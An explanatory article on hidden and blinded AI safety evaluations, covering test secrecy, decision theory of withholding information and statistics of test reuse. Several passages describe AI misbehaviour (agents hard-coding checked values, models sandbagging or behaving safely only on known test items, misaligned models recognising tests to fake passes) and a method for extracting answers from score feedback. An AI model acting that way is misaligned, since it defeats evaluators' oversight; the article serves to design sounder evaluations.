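# Hidden and Blinded Tests in AI Evaluation: When to Withhold Test Information from Model Trainers

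## What is withheld, from whom, and for what purpose

An AI evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves by giving it questions or tasks and scoring its responses. Developers run many such tests on their own models, and outside organisations, including government institutes and non-profit auditors, run others. Suppose an outside evaluator has written 500 safety prompts, each asking a chatbot for something it should refuse, such as help with a cyberattack. No one has published the prompts or run them on a model. A developer about to release a new model asks the evaluator to test it. The evaluator has to decide whether to let the developer see the prompts.

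The figure of 500 is hypothetical, but evaluators do keep such reserves. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a Google model with prompts from one such reserve, on hazards that range from chemical weapons to self-harm. The paper also explains why keeping prompts secret takes effort. If a model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), evaluators can run the test on their own machines without showing anyone the prompts. Most evaluators cannot get the weights of a proprietary model. They use it through an API, an interface that the developer operates, so the developer receives every prompt in plain text unless they take special precautions.

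Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare the problem to an exam in which a perfect score means nothing if the student has seen the questions beforehand. The comparison is only partly fair because, as Truong, Wang and colleagues note in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, human candidates can remember only a little of an exam, whereas testing through an API discloses the full text of every question each time.

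### Training, validation and test data

Machine learning already has terms for separating training data from data kept out of training, and the EU's AI Act defines them in law, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. Training data is used to fit the system's learnable parameters, which for a language model are its weights. Validation data is used to evaluate the trained system and to tune everything else, such as how long training runs, partly to prevent overfitting, in which a model matches the examples it has seen but does poorly on new ones. Testing data provides an independent evaluation that confirms the system's expected performance before it goes on the market.

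These definitions depend on how the data is used. If the evaluator runs the 500 prompts once, just before release, they are test data. If the developer scores five versions of the model on them and releases the best, they are validation data, and if it trains the model to refuse them, they are training data. Evaluators can spoil their own tests in the same way. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the British government's AI Security Institute warns that evaluators overestimate a model's abilities when they use the same tasks to work out how to get the best performance from it and to score it. The institute keeps separate tasks for each purpose.

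A *held-out test* is a test whose content plays no part in training the model it measures. A *blinded test* is one in which a named party does not know the content, who is running the test, or that a test is under way. A test can have either property without the other. If trainers know the questions in a public test but filter them out of the training data, the test is held-out but not blinded. If an automated crawler collects the questions from an obscure web page and the model learns them in training, but no trainer has read them, the test is blinded to the trainers but not held-out. The second case is an example of *contamination*, the presence of test content, or close variants of it, in a model's training data.

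Other sources use "blind" more loosely, to cover held-out and blinded at once. *Towards CRISP-ML(Q)* (2020), a process guide for machine-learning projects, uses "blind-test" for an extra dataset that a team stores for the final evaluation and never shares with any partner. NIST, the US standards agency, offers developers voluntary testing on "blind data" in a sequestered environment.

In a drug trial, "double-blind" means that neither the patients nor the researchers who treat and assess them know who is getting the drug and who the placebo, so their expectations cannot colour the result. In the pilot that Google announced in August 2026, it meant that the evaluator could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the evaluator's prompts. Google could not see the model's responses either, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class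 AI model*, an announcement by OpenMined, the non-profit whose software coordinated the test. Each side withheld the information it wanted to protect. Both sides knew which model was under test and who was testing it, so neither was blind in the drug-trial sense.

A test whose graders do not know which model wrote each answer more closely resembles a blinded drug trial. For example, visitors to the public website Chatbot Arena vote between replies from two models without knowing which models wrote them. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, asks evaluators what blinding safeguards they used and how they assessed whether the blinding had worked. The term "blinded" is therefore unclear unless the writer specifies what information is withheld and from whom.

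### What an evaluator can hide, and from whom

Truong and colleagues divide a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, into content and design. The content comprises the questions, the answer key, the rule for deciding whether a response matches the key, and the formula that combines item scores into one number. The design is the statement of what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does. An evaluator can publish the design and keep the content private. An evaluator may also hide when the test runs, who runs it, and what the results were, even when the questions are public.

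| Item | Party most often kept from it | What that party could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Trainers | Put them, or close variants, into the training data |
| Answers | Trainers; the model during the test | Teach them by rote; look them up |
| Scoring rule | Trainers; the model during the test | Raise the number without improving the behaviour |
| Task range | Trainers | Concentrate safety training on the tested subjects |
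| Scores | Trainers | Keep whichever of many versions happens to do best |
| Timing | Trainers and management; the model | Supply a special version for the day; behave differently during the test |
| Tester's identity | The developer's staff; the model | Treat the tester's account differently from a customer's |

The scoring rule is the least obvious item to withhold. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give the example of a classifier whose owner knows that the evaluator will look at its true positive rate. For a filter that blocks dangerous requests, this rate is the share of dangerous requests it catches, and the owner can raise it to 100% by blocking every request, including harmless ones. Keeping the rule secret would prevent this, but so would a better rule that also counted the harmless requests blocked.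 The evaluator could publish that better rule, so some of the reasons for hiding a scoring rule are really reasons to improve it.

*Trainers* here means the people and automated processes inside a developer that change a model's weights or choose its training data. Even if a developer's staff never open the evaluator's prompts, a routine that collects material for the next training run may pick them up from server logs. Developers offer contracts and promises not to log. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, accept that prompts could still leak by accident under such arrangements, and Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify that a developer is keeping a no-logging promise. Because of such risks, the makers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set and kept their fully private set away from the API.

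A developer's evaluation staff can have access to a test that their colleagues cannot see. *Data-Centric Governance* (2023) describes a hypothetical company, G-Corp, where a data team gives the evaluation data to a verification team but does not tell the engineers who build the model what the data contains or how it was gathered. The verification team then reports results without revealing anything about the questions. A related idea in auditing is the "clean team", which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines as staff who may see confidential information because they are separate from their organisation's competitive decisions. An outside evaluator can share the 500 prompts with such a team if it trusts them, but otherwise must hide the prompts from the whole company, including managers, who need the score to decide on release but have no obvious need to see the questions.

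Finally, test information can be withheld from the model itself. This is a separate task from withholding it from trainers, because a model can cheat during a test even if its trainers never saw the questions. In late 2025, CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, published advice on preventing such cheating by agents, which are models that act through software tools over many steps. An agent with a coding task may write a program that just returns the values it can see the tests checking for. CAISI suggests adding checks that the agent does not know about and that use different values, so that the hard-coded program fails. It also runs its own coding evaluations offline so that the agent cannot look up solutions on the internet.

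### Three uses of a result

How much an evaluator loses by hiding the prompts depends on what the developer will do with the result. The developer may use it to decide whether to release the model, to choose among candidate models, or to change a model by training.

The people deciding whether to release a model need a score and some reason to believe it, but they don't need to see the prompts. The decision reveals very little about the prompts to the model's trainers, because a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information.

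Choosing among models leaks more information, since picking the best of 16 candidates can reveal up to four bits each time, and developers choose often. *Data-Centric Governance* describes a second imaginary company, N-Corp, whose engineers receive the evaluation data and know the risk of overfitting. Under pressure to improve, they repeatedly change the model's architecture in response to its scores. The system passes verification but under-performs after deployment. The example proves nothing about real companies, but it illustrates how engineers can overfit to a test without training on any of its questions.

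Training is the use that requires the test content itself. To teach a model to refuse a kind of request, trainers need examples of the requests it failed to refuse, and a total score doesn't include any. In its guidance for developers, Google says its model teams run "development evaluations" throughout training, while a separate group runs "assurance evaluations" for governance and review and gives the model teams only high-level insights.

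Outside evaluators often want to use one test for several purposes. The AI Security Institute says that its evaluations help decision-makers judge whether a system's safeguards are sufficient for deployment, and that developers could strengthen those safeguards after feedback on specific attacks. Both uses are worthwhile, but once developers have trained the model against those attacks, repeating them gives much weaker evidence of how the model would respond to a new attack.

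### The two costs

A test may stop being a good measure once the evaluator reveals it. Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable when people make it a target. If a developer earns approval when its model refuses the 500 test prompts, it can train the model to refuse those prompts without making it any safer on others.

A model can be trained on test material without anyone intending it. Truong and colleagues cite an informal check of GPT-4 on programming puzzles from the website Codeforces, in which the model solved ten out of ten old problems and none of ten recent ones. The sample is small and the recent problems may have been harder, but memorised solutions are a natural explanation. Developers could also misuse test information deliberately. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer who knows the tasks could train a model to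 hide a dangerous ability on them, or to behave safely only on them. Access to the prompts can hurt an honest developer too, because an outsider who sees its high score cannot tell that it left them out of training.

When a test is hidden, trainers cannot learn from it what to repair, and outsiders cannot check it. Suppose the model refuses 430 of the 500 prompts. The trainers learn that it failed on the other 70, but not what those failures have in common. Outsiders cannot tell whether the 70 were real failures or the prompts were badly written. Truong and colleagues make this complaint about SEAL, a set of private leaderboards run by the data company Scale AI. They say researchers cannot reproduce the results, study the errors or confirm that no model had seen the questions before. Scale AI also sells training data to developers, so outsiders may worry about a conflict of interest as well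 as mistakes.

Secrecy can even make the test itself worse. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic on an audit of one of its models by ARC (now METR). After reading the final report, Anthropic's staff concluded that they could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if they had known more about the method. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models. They propose giving evaluators more access to the model and more information about it, and accepting that evaluators will rediscover some of what the developer already knew in exchange for independence. This helps evaluators find faults, but trainers still have to learn enough about the faults to fix them.

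Evaluators can also withhold only part of a test. CAISI proposes sharing data on a representative subset of tasks. With the 500 prompts, the evaluator might release 100 at random and keep 400. Trainers and outsiders would then have real examples to work on, and the evaluator could use the other 400 to check whether a fix also works on prompts the trainers haven't seen. Testing on 400 prompts instead of 500 would reduce precision only slightly, raising the standard error from about 1.6 to 1.7 percentage points at a refusal rate of 86%. A larger concern is that if the same few people wrote all 500 prompts, the 100 released may reveal a good deal about the 400 withheld.

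## Decision theory: when a single developer gains by not seeing the test

A developer may train a model, test it and decide whether to release it all by itself, with no outsider reacting to what it does. Whether its trainers should see the test questions is then a problem in decision theory, the study of how an agent with given beliefs and goals should choose. The best-known theorem on the subject supports letting them see the questions, because an agent that reasons correctly cannot expect to do worse by learning something for free before it acts.

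The *value of information* is the expected payoff of deciding after seeing a signal minus the expected payoff of deciding without it. For example, a developer might have a model that is safe with probability 0.7. Releasing a safe model gains the developer 10, releasing an unsafe one loses 30, and holding the model back gives 0. Without a test, releasing has an expected payoff of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2, so the developer holds the model back and gets 0.

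Now suppose a hidden test passes 90% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones. If the developer releases the model only when it passes, it expects to gain 0.7 × 0.9 × 10 = 6.3 from safe releases and to lose 0.3 × 0.1 × 30 = 0.9 on unsafe ones. The test is worth the difference, 5.4. A perfect test would be worth 7.

### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* that the value of free information is never negative. Skyrms sets out the proof in *The Value of Knowledge* and finds an earlier version in two manuscript pages Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s.

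The argument is short. Let A be the act that is best without the test. Its expected payoff is the average of its payoffs after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. An agent that waits for the result can still choose A, and will choose something else only if that has a higher expected payoff given the result. So it does at least as well as A after every result, and therefore on average. In symbols, with P(e) for the probability of result e and U(a | e) for the expected payoff of act a given that result:

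Σₑ P(e) · maxₐ U(a | e) ≥ maxₐ Σₑ P(e) · U(a | e)

The left side is the average payoff when the agent sees the test result and then picks the best act. The right side is the highest average payoff the agent can get from a single act chosen without seeing the result. The two are equal only when one act is best whatever the result, in which case the test is of no use to the agent. In the release example, the best act changes from holding back to releasing when the model passes, so the test has positive value.

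The theorem concerns expected payoffs, so running the test can still leave the developer worse off in individual cases. In the example, about 4.5% of the models that pass the test are unsafe, and on each of them the developer loses 30 that it would have kept without the test. Good argued that the developer cannot foresee such a loss when it decides whether to run the test.

### Comparing one test with another

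Good compared having a test with having none, while the statistician David Blackwell asked in the early 1950s when one test is better than another for everybody. He used "experiment" to mean any procedure whose result depends on the state of the world. One experiment is at least as informative as a second if someone who had only the first result could imitate the second by adding random noise to the first. Blackwell proved that this holds exactly when every decision-maker, whatever their payoffs and prior beliefs, does at least as well with the first experiment as with the second.

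No developer should prefer a test that passes 90% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones to the test that passes 90% and 10%. Anyone with the better test can imitate the worse one by randomly changing 2.5% of the passes to fails and 22.5% of the fails to passes. In the release example, the worse test is worth 3.6.

Many pairs of tests have no such ranking. In the release example, a lenient test that passes every safe model and 40% of unsafe ones is worth 3.4, compared with 5.4 for the stricter test. But if the loss from releasing an unsafe model were only 5, the lenient test would be worth 6.4 and the stricter one 6.15. Neither test's results can be reproduced from the other's, so the better choice depends on the developer's gains and losses.

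The ordering does rank the forms in which a developer might receive the same test. A developer with the full record of questions and model answers can compute the score, and one with the score and the pass mark can compute the verdict. The full record is therefore at least as informative as the score, and the score at least as informative as the verdict, provided that showing the developer more of the test does not change how the test works.

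### The conditions

An ideal trainer could read all 500 prompts in the reserve described earlier and then, if that were best, train the model exactly as it would have done without them. Reading the prompts would add to its options and take none away, so it could never expect to lose. Anyone who wants to hide the prompts from a developer for the developer's own good must therefore name a condition of the theorem that fails. The main ones are:

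- The information is free.
- The agent is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly and then choose the best act.
- Looking changes neither the state of the world, nor what each act would pay, nor how anyone else behaves.
- The agent's beliefs are precise probabilities.

London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, give a similar list of conditions and credit the people who showed how each can fail. One of them, Jack Hirshleifer, showed in 1971 that information can do harm when other people react to someone having acquired it. This cannot happen to a developer acting alone.

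The theorem is also about an agent's own choice to look. Neth notes in *Rational Aversion to Information* that Good himself showed in 1974 that the argument does not extend to deciding whether someone else should learn more before they choose. An evaluator can therefore refuse to share its prompts with a developer without contradicting the theorem, even if the developer would be right to want them.

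### Cost

Reading and using information takes effort. In *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018) model an agent that must guess whether a hidden bit is 0 or 1. It can first read a series of signals, each right more than half the time. The agent gains 1 point for a correct guess and loses a small fraction of a point for each signal it reads. After a certain number of signals, the deduction for reading another exceeds its expected benefit, so a rational agent ignores the rest. For example, if each signal is right 70% of the time and the deduction is 0.02 points, an agent that fixes the number in advance should read five. Reading seven would raise its chance of a correct guess from 84% to 87%, an expected gain of about 0.03 points, but would deduct another 0.04.

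The cost of reading test questions explains why a developer might leave the file unopened, but not why it would want someone to lock the file, since it can simply choose not to read it. Cost matters more to the choice between a hidden test and an open one when keeping the test hidden is expensive.

Halpern and colleagues also show that the usual formula for the value of information can undervalue it. Suppose a secret number is in a safe with a 40-digit binary combination. An agent that learns the first 20 digits learns nothing about the secret, so by the usual formula those digits are worth nothing. But they reduce the combinations left to try from about a trillion to about a million, which is very valuable to an agent that has to try them. Test questions can help trainers in the same way. A developer with unlimited time could find every request that its model wrongly answers, but a list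 of 70 such requests gives it a place to start.

### When looking changes the thing tested

Skyrms uses a scene from an Abbott and Costello film to illustrate the condition that observing must not change the state of the world. Costello has to keep a match dry until they need it. When Abbott asks for the last time whether he is sure it is dry, Costello replies that he lit it a little while ago to make sure. Lighting the match showed that it was dry but also used it up.

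*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* (Schwarz) gives a closer parallel to a test. A reader prefers a crime novel to a biography because of the suspense. Before choosing, the reader can look at a plot summary that names the villain. After seeing it, the reader would choose the biography, and so does better by not looking. The villain's name has no bearing on how good the novel is, but knowing it spoils the suspense, whoever the villain is. Likewise, it matters little to a developer which 500 prompts the evaluator wrote, as long as the score still reflects how the model treats other prompts after the trainers have seen these.

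One assumption in Schwarz's reconstruction of Good's proof is, roughly, that finding out the answer does not itself change how likely an act is to bring a given payoff. The policy "release the model if it passes" violates this assumption once trainers use the questions, because a pass is then weaker evidence of safety. A commenter on Schwarz's essay objects that reading a spoiled novel is a different act from reading an unspoiled one. If releasing after a seen test is likewise a different act from releasing after an unseen one, the theorem still holds, but it no longer gives the developer a reason to look, because looking replaces the test the developer could have run with a worse one.

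Philosophers have argued more about another kind of dependence, in which an act is evidence about the state of the world but does not affect it. In Newcomb's problem, an agent may take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if she foresaw that the agent would take it alone. Skyrms supposes that the agent may peek into the opaque box before choosing. Evidential decision theory, which ranks acts by how good an outcome the agent would expect on learning that it had done them, advises against peeking. The agent knows that after peeking it would take both boxes whatever it saw, so peeking is evidence that the opaque box is empty.

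Skyrms argues that Good's theorem holds in causal decision theory, which ranks acts by what they bring about. Schwarz doubts it. In one of his examples, a psychologist has put $1 into whichever of two boxes she thinks the agent would pick without help. The agent can then read a note that is 90% reliable about where the dollar is. The agent can expect the full dollar without the note but only 90 cents with it. The dispute has little bearing on AI tests, because trainers who use test questions cause a change in the model, and that change counts in ranking the options under both theories.

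### When training cannot ignore what it receives

An ideal trainer that sees the test questions can set them aside, but real training processes often cannot. The usual method feeds a language model examples in batches and, after each batch, adjusts the weights to make the desired answers more probable. If a batch contains a test question and its answer, the adjustment makes that answer more probable too, because the method has no step that identifies test items and excludes them.

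Neth stresses that Good's theorem requires an agent both to update correctly and to be certain that it will. Neth argues that a rational agent should rarely be so certain, because its response to evidence is as uncertain as other future events. A person might have a stroke, for instance. Once an agent allows some chance of responding wrongly, maximising expected payoff can require it to refuse free and relevant information. Neth suggests this may help explain why some people refuse medical tests.

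Neth's horse race example can be extended to put a number on this. Two horses are equally likely to win, and a bet on either gains $1 if it wins and loses $2 if it doesn't, so the best choice is not to bet. An accurate weather forecast would show which horse has a 75% chance of winning, and a bet on that horse gains 25 cents on average. But a gambler who misreads the forecast and backs the weaker horse loses $1.25 on average. If the chance of this mistake is above one in six, the gambler should refuse to hear the forecast.

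A developer can be in the gambler's position even if its engineers would have handled the test questions properly, because it only needs to be unsure that they will. Skyrms gives the example of Ulysses, who expects the sirens' song to persuade him that the rocks are harmless. He now thinks that belief would be false, so he arranges not to hear the song. Similarly, a developer has reason to avoid receiving the test files if its crawler might add them to the next training run.

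If a filter reliably keeps the 500 prompts out of the training data, staff can read them without the risk that the model will train on them. Blinding the staff becomes worthwhile if the filter is unreliable or if the staff, like the engineers in the N-Corp example, would change the model in response to what they read.

### Hiding the test or repairing the model

The release example shows how much a developer can lose by seeing the test. Suppose exposure to the test items makes unsafe models pass more often, while 90% of safe models still pass. If unsafe models pass at rate q, and the developer releases only models that pass, the test is worth max(0, 6.3 − 9q). Its value falls from 5.4 at q = 0.1 to 2.7 at q = 0.4, and to zero once q reaches 0.7.

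At q = 0.7 the test still passes safe models more often than unsafe ones. But a passing model is then only 75% likely to be safe, which is exactly the level at which the expected gain and loss from release cancel out. A partly leaked test can therefore separate good models from bad in a statistical comparison and still be useless for deciding on release. (Above about q = 0.92, failing the test would be a better sign of safety than passing it, and a developer could in principle release the models that fail. The formula leaves this case out.)

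Trainers who see the items can also repair the model. In the extreme case, seeing the items makes the test completely uninformative, the developer has no other test, and training on the items makes a share f of the unsafe models safe. The probability that the model is safe rises to 0.7 + 0.3f, and the developer releases it if the expected payoff is positive. Revealing the items is then worth max(0, 12f − 2). This is zero unless trainers repair more than a sixth of unsafe models, and it exceeds the hidden test's value of 5.4 only when f is above about 0.62.

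An ideal trainer would look at the items, work out f, and then either use the items for repair or leave the model alone and run the test as before, whichever had the higher payoff. The real developer loses 5.4 if it looks and finds that the repairs do not work, because it can no longer run the unspoiled test.

The threshold of 0.62 depends heavily on the loss from an unsafe release. The next table varies only that loss.

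| Loss from releasing an unsafe model | Expected payoff with no test | Expected payoff with the hidden test | Share of unsafe models that trainers must repair for revealing to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.0 | 6.0 | more than 0.33 |
| 30 | 0 | 5.4 | more than 0.62 |
| 100 | 0 | 3.3 | more than 0.80 |

A fairly modest repair justifies giving up the test when mistakes do little harm. If mistakes do serious harm, the developer needs either a very thorough repair or the hidden test, which is its only way to catch the models that the repair missed.

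A hidden test also has running costs, such as separate computers and separate staff to handle the information withheld from trainers. If these total k, the hidden test is worth 5.4 − k, and revealing the test is better when f exceeds (7.4 − k)/12. With k = 1, the threshold falls from 0.62 to 0.53, and each further unit of cost lowers it by about 0.08. Once k reaches 5.4, the hidden test is not worth running, and the remaining alternative to revealing is to hold the model back. Revealing is better than that when f exceeds one sixth. Any repair cost raises the threshold at the same rate.

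The developer could also show its trainers some of the items and hide the others. Suppose the visible items let them repair 30% of unsafe models, the repaired models pass the hidden items as often as other safe models do, and only 10% of the models that remain unsafe pass the hidden items. The expected payoff is then 6.48, which is higher than for hiding everything. Revealing everything, with the same rate of repair, would yield only 1.6. But hiding everything would have been better if more than about 27% of the models that remain unsafe after training on the visible items pass the hidden ones.

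### Imprecise beliefs

The calculations so far assume that the developer has an exact probability for everything. When the evidence does not support a single figure, some theorists use a set of probabilities instead. Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, argue that an agent with such beliefs is sometimes better off ignoring information, even when it is relevant to what the agent wants to predict. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld reached a similar conclusion in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008).

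The mechanism is *dilation*, in which new evidence makes a precise belief vague. With the payoffs of the release example, a developer that is 80% sure its model is safe has an expected payoff of 2 from releasing it. The developer may first run a test whose accuracy, the share of models of either kind that it classifies correctly, could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. If the model passes, the probability that it is safe lies between 73% and 97%. If it fails, the probability lies between 31% and 86%. Either result replaces the definite 80% with a range that extends below the 75% needed for release. A developer that always acts on the worst case in the range will therefore hold the model back whatever the result and lose the expected payoff of 2, so by its own reckoning it should be willing to give up some of that payoff to avoid the test.

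Many decision theorists see such cases as evidence against the rule for choosing, not as a defence of ignorance. Neth cites several who reject rival theories because those theories let an agent turn down free evidence. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld left open whether a theory of rational choice must rule out turning down free evidence. If it must, they wrote, the only suitable theory they know of is the standard one with a single probability distribution, subject to some technical conditions on infinite sets of possibilities.

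The example gives little reason to keep AI test questions secret. The problem was uncertainty about the test's accuracy, and hiding the questions would make that accuracy harder to establish. The developer would do better to try the test on models already known to be safe or unsafe, or to ask the evaluator for evidence that the test measures what it is supposed to measure.

### How much information can be worth

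Good's theorem gives a lower bound on the value of information but no upper bound. *What You Earn from What You Learn* (Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues, October 2026) gives an upper bound for decisions by a single agent. The paper models a decision as a tree in which the agent chooses at some branchings and chance decides at others. It groups together the points that the agent cannot tell apart, and it represents new information by splitting a group. The bound is the largest factor by which the information could raise the agent's best expected payoff, for any choice of payoffs that includes no negative ones.

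Their example is a buyer of a used car that is equally likely to be good or a lemon. Suppose that buying a good car or declining a lemon has a payoff of 1, and either mistake has a payoff of 0. An uninformed buyer must make the same choice in both cases and expects 0.5. A buyer with a perfect inspection report always gets 1, so the factor is 2, and no other payoffs would make it larger. This maximum is the same whatever the odds. If 70% of the cars were good, for example, a larger payoff for declining a lemon would bring the factor back to 2.

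For more complicated decisions, Berker and colleagues turn the problem into a graph-colouring problem. They fix a plan for the informed agent and draw a dot for each outcome that the plan can reach. They join two dots with a line if no plan open to the uninformed agent could reach both, because those outcomes require different acts at points that this agent cannot tell apart. They then give the dots weights with the largest possible total, subject to the limit that no set of dots without lines between them weighs more than 1 in total. Mathematicians call this maximum the *fractional chromatic number* of the graph. It is related to the smallest number of colours needed to give joined dots different colours.

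The weights represent payoffs, scaled by the chance of reaching each outcome. The informed agent collects the weight of every dot, while the uninformed agent can collect only a set of dots with no lines between them, whose weights total at most 1. The total weight of all the dots is therefore the factor by which information helps. Berker and colleagues prove that the ceiling is the largest such factor over all the informed agent's plans. The used-car problem has two dots with a line between them, which gives a factor of 2.

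If the agent forgets nothing, the ceiling on the value of complete information about the state of the world is always a whole number. But the ceiling on the value of recall, the gain from remembering one's own earlier observations and choices, can be a fraction. For example, the ceiling is 2.5 for five dots joined in a ring, because any three of them include a joined pair, so each dot can have a weight of one half.

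Berker and colleagues prove that finding the ceiling for complete information is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The problem becomes manageable when each group of indistinguishable points is small. Finding the ceiling for recall is harder still, unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false.

The ceiling is a poor measure of how good a particular test is. In the release example it would be 2 for both a perfect test and a coin toss, because the payoffs that produce the maximum may depend on the verdict itself and not only on whether the model is safe. The ceiling also requires that no payoff be negative, so it doesn't apply to the release example as it stands. The developer there gets 0 without a test and 7 with a perfect one, so the ratio has no finite value. Adding 30 to every payoff would remove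 the negative numbers without changing any decision, but the ratio would then be 37 to 30, or about 1.23.

The theorem also cannot show information doing harm, because Berker and colleagues let the agent distinguish more points but keep the tree and its chances fixed, so the factor is always at least 1. A developer whose trainers see the test may change those chances, as when q rises from 0.1 to 0.7. The result covers only one decision-maker, and Berker and colleagues note that a better memory can leave a player worse off in two-player games.

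## Statistics: choosing a model with a hidden test, training on it, and reusing it

When a model fails a hidden safety test, its developer can discard the model and train another by a different method, or add the test to training and penalise failure. Either approach may produce a model that passes, but the two passes are not equally good evidence of safety.

### Choosing and training

An *aligned* model pursues the goals its developers intend. Suppose a developer has a long list of ideas for training one, but only one idea in ten works and nobody knows which. Suppose also that 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones pass a hidden test. If the developer trained 1,000 models, each using an idea picked at random, about 100 would be aligned, and about 90 of those would pass. About 90 of the 900 misaligned models would also pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being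 aligned, compared with 10% for a model picked without the test.

Since 18% of models pass, the developer would have to train between five and six on average to find one that passes. A second test, equally accurate and with independent errors, would raise the chance of alignment to 90% and the average number of models trained to 11.

Suppose instead that the developer trains on the test, and that a small change to the weights would let any failing misaligned model pass. Training that penalises failure will probably make this small change, because making the model aligned would take a much larger one. Almost every model then passes, and the chance that a passing model is aligned stays at about 10%. The 50% follows from the assumptions by arithmetic, but the 10% is a guess about how training behaves.

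The benefit of choosing depends on how good the ideas and the test are. A pass multiplies the odds that a model is aligned by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the pass rate of aligned models divided by the pass rate of misaligned ones. In the example, the ratio is 9, so a pass raises the odds from 1:9 to 1:1. If only 1% of models were aligned and the ratio were 2, a pass would raise the odds from 1:99 to 2:99, which is about a 2% chance of being aligned.

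Several weak tests can make up for the lack of a strong one. Passing seven independent tests, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would raise the chance that a model is aligned from 1% to 56%. But if each test passes 90% of aligned models and 45% of misaligned ones, the developer would have to train about 118 models to find one that passes all seven.

The calculation also assumes that each idea works or fails independently of the others. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that alignment is easy and every idea works, and a 90% chance that it is hard and none does. If the first model passes, it still has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the first fails and the second passes, the second has a 10% chance, and if two fail before the third passes, the third has about a 1% chance, because each failure is evidence that alignment is hard. A developer who ignores the failures and keeps training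 will eventually get a pass whether alignment is easy or hard, so the overall chance of ending up with an aligned model is 10%, the same as with no test.

### When training on the test is better

As with the repairs in the release example, training on a test may make more models aligned even as it lowers the test's likelihood ratio. The developer should compare the product of the ratio and the odds of alignment under each policy. In the original example, if training on the test lowers the ratio from 9 to 3, training is better than choosing when it raises the share of aligned models from 10% to more than 25%. If the ratio falls to 1, a pass is no evidence of alignment, and the share must rise above 50%, or above only 2% with the weak test and the 1% starting share. Developers therefore lose little by training on a test that was already of little use for choosing models.

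One reason the share might rise is that a model early in training may be too weak to evade the test, so it can pass only by behaving well. If habits formed early tend to last, training on the test at that stage could produce more aligned models, even though a finished, more capable model could easily fake a pass.

The number of models a developer can afford to train also matters. If it can afford only one, that model has an 82% chance of failing the hidden test in the original example, which would leave the developer with nothing to release. Such a developer may care more about the chance that its only model is aligned than about how much a pass would prove.

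A developer with money for many runs can train several models on each idea, compare their pass rates, and drop the ideas that do badly. This works better than discarding failed models one at a time. The developer is still using the test to choose and not to train, but the results now guide what it tries next, and doing this repeatedly makes the test gradually less reliable.

### Tests that make the same mistakes

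The rise from 50% to 90% with a second test depended on the two tests making independent errors. If a misaligned model that wrongly passes one test is likely to pass the other, the second test adds less evidence. If the two tests' results have correlation ρ among aligned models and the same correlation among misaligned ones, the probability that a model that passes both is aligned is (0.9 + 0.1ρ)/(1 + ρ).

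| Correlation between the tests' errors | Chance that a model that passes both is aligned |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 83% |
| 0.25 | 74% |
| 0.5 | 63% |
| 1 | 50% |

Adding more tests of the same kind may not help. Suppose that 5% of misaligned models can recognise such tests and pass all of them, while the other misaligned models pass each test about 5% of the time, so that misaligned models as a group still pass a single test about 10% of the time. After a model passes two tests, the chance that it is aligned rises to 63%. Passing a third lowers that chance slightly, to 62%, because the third test rejects a tenth of the remaining aligned models but a smaller share of the remaining misaligned ones, nearly all of which can recognise the tests. The evaluator would do better to add a different kind of test, for example by combining a test of behaviour with a *probe*, a simple classifier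 that predicts a property of the model from its internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt).

### How a hidden test wears out

The analysis so far has assumed that the test's pass rates stay fixed however often the developer uses it. But a test is a finite list of items, and a model may do better on those items than on others of the same kind. Statisticians have studied how large this difference can get when a test is reused. Their results do not show whether a model that does well on all such items is aligned.

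The simplest case is one in which the developer picks all its models before seeing any scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard bound, which combines an inequality due to the statistician Wassily Hoeffding with the fact that the chance of at least one error is no more than the sum of the chances of each. For k models and n items, the probability that any model's score differs from its true value by more than ε is at most

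2k · exp(−2ε²n)

Setting this to 5% gives a margin of error of √(ln(40k)/2n). For a test with 1,000 items, the margin is 4.3 percentage points for one model and 7.3 points for 1,000 models. For the reserve of 500 prompts, the margins are 6.1 and 10.3 points. The margin grows slowly as more models are tested, because it depends on the logarithm of their number. Keeping the margin at 4.3 points for 1,000 models would require about 2,900 items.

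The bound no longer applies under *adaptive reuse*, when developers choose the next model to test based on earlier scores on the same hidden test. The error can then grow as √(k/n), so a thousand submissions can make a thousand-item test almost useless.

### How scores give away answers

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and the evaluator reports exact scores. A participant can submit any set of answers, change one answer, and submit again. The score rises by 0.1 percentage points if the new answer is right and falls by the same amount if the old one was. By repeating this for each question, the participant can learn every answer in 1,001 submissions.

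Rounding the scores makes this trick harder, but Blum and Hardt describe another attack that works as long as the rounding error is no more than 1/√n, or about 3 points for 1,000 questions:

1. Submit many sets of random answers.
2. Keep the sets that score at least 50%.
3. For each question, give the answer that most of the kept sets give.

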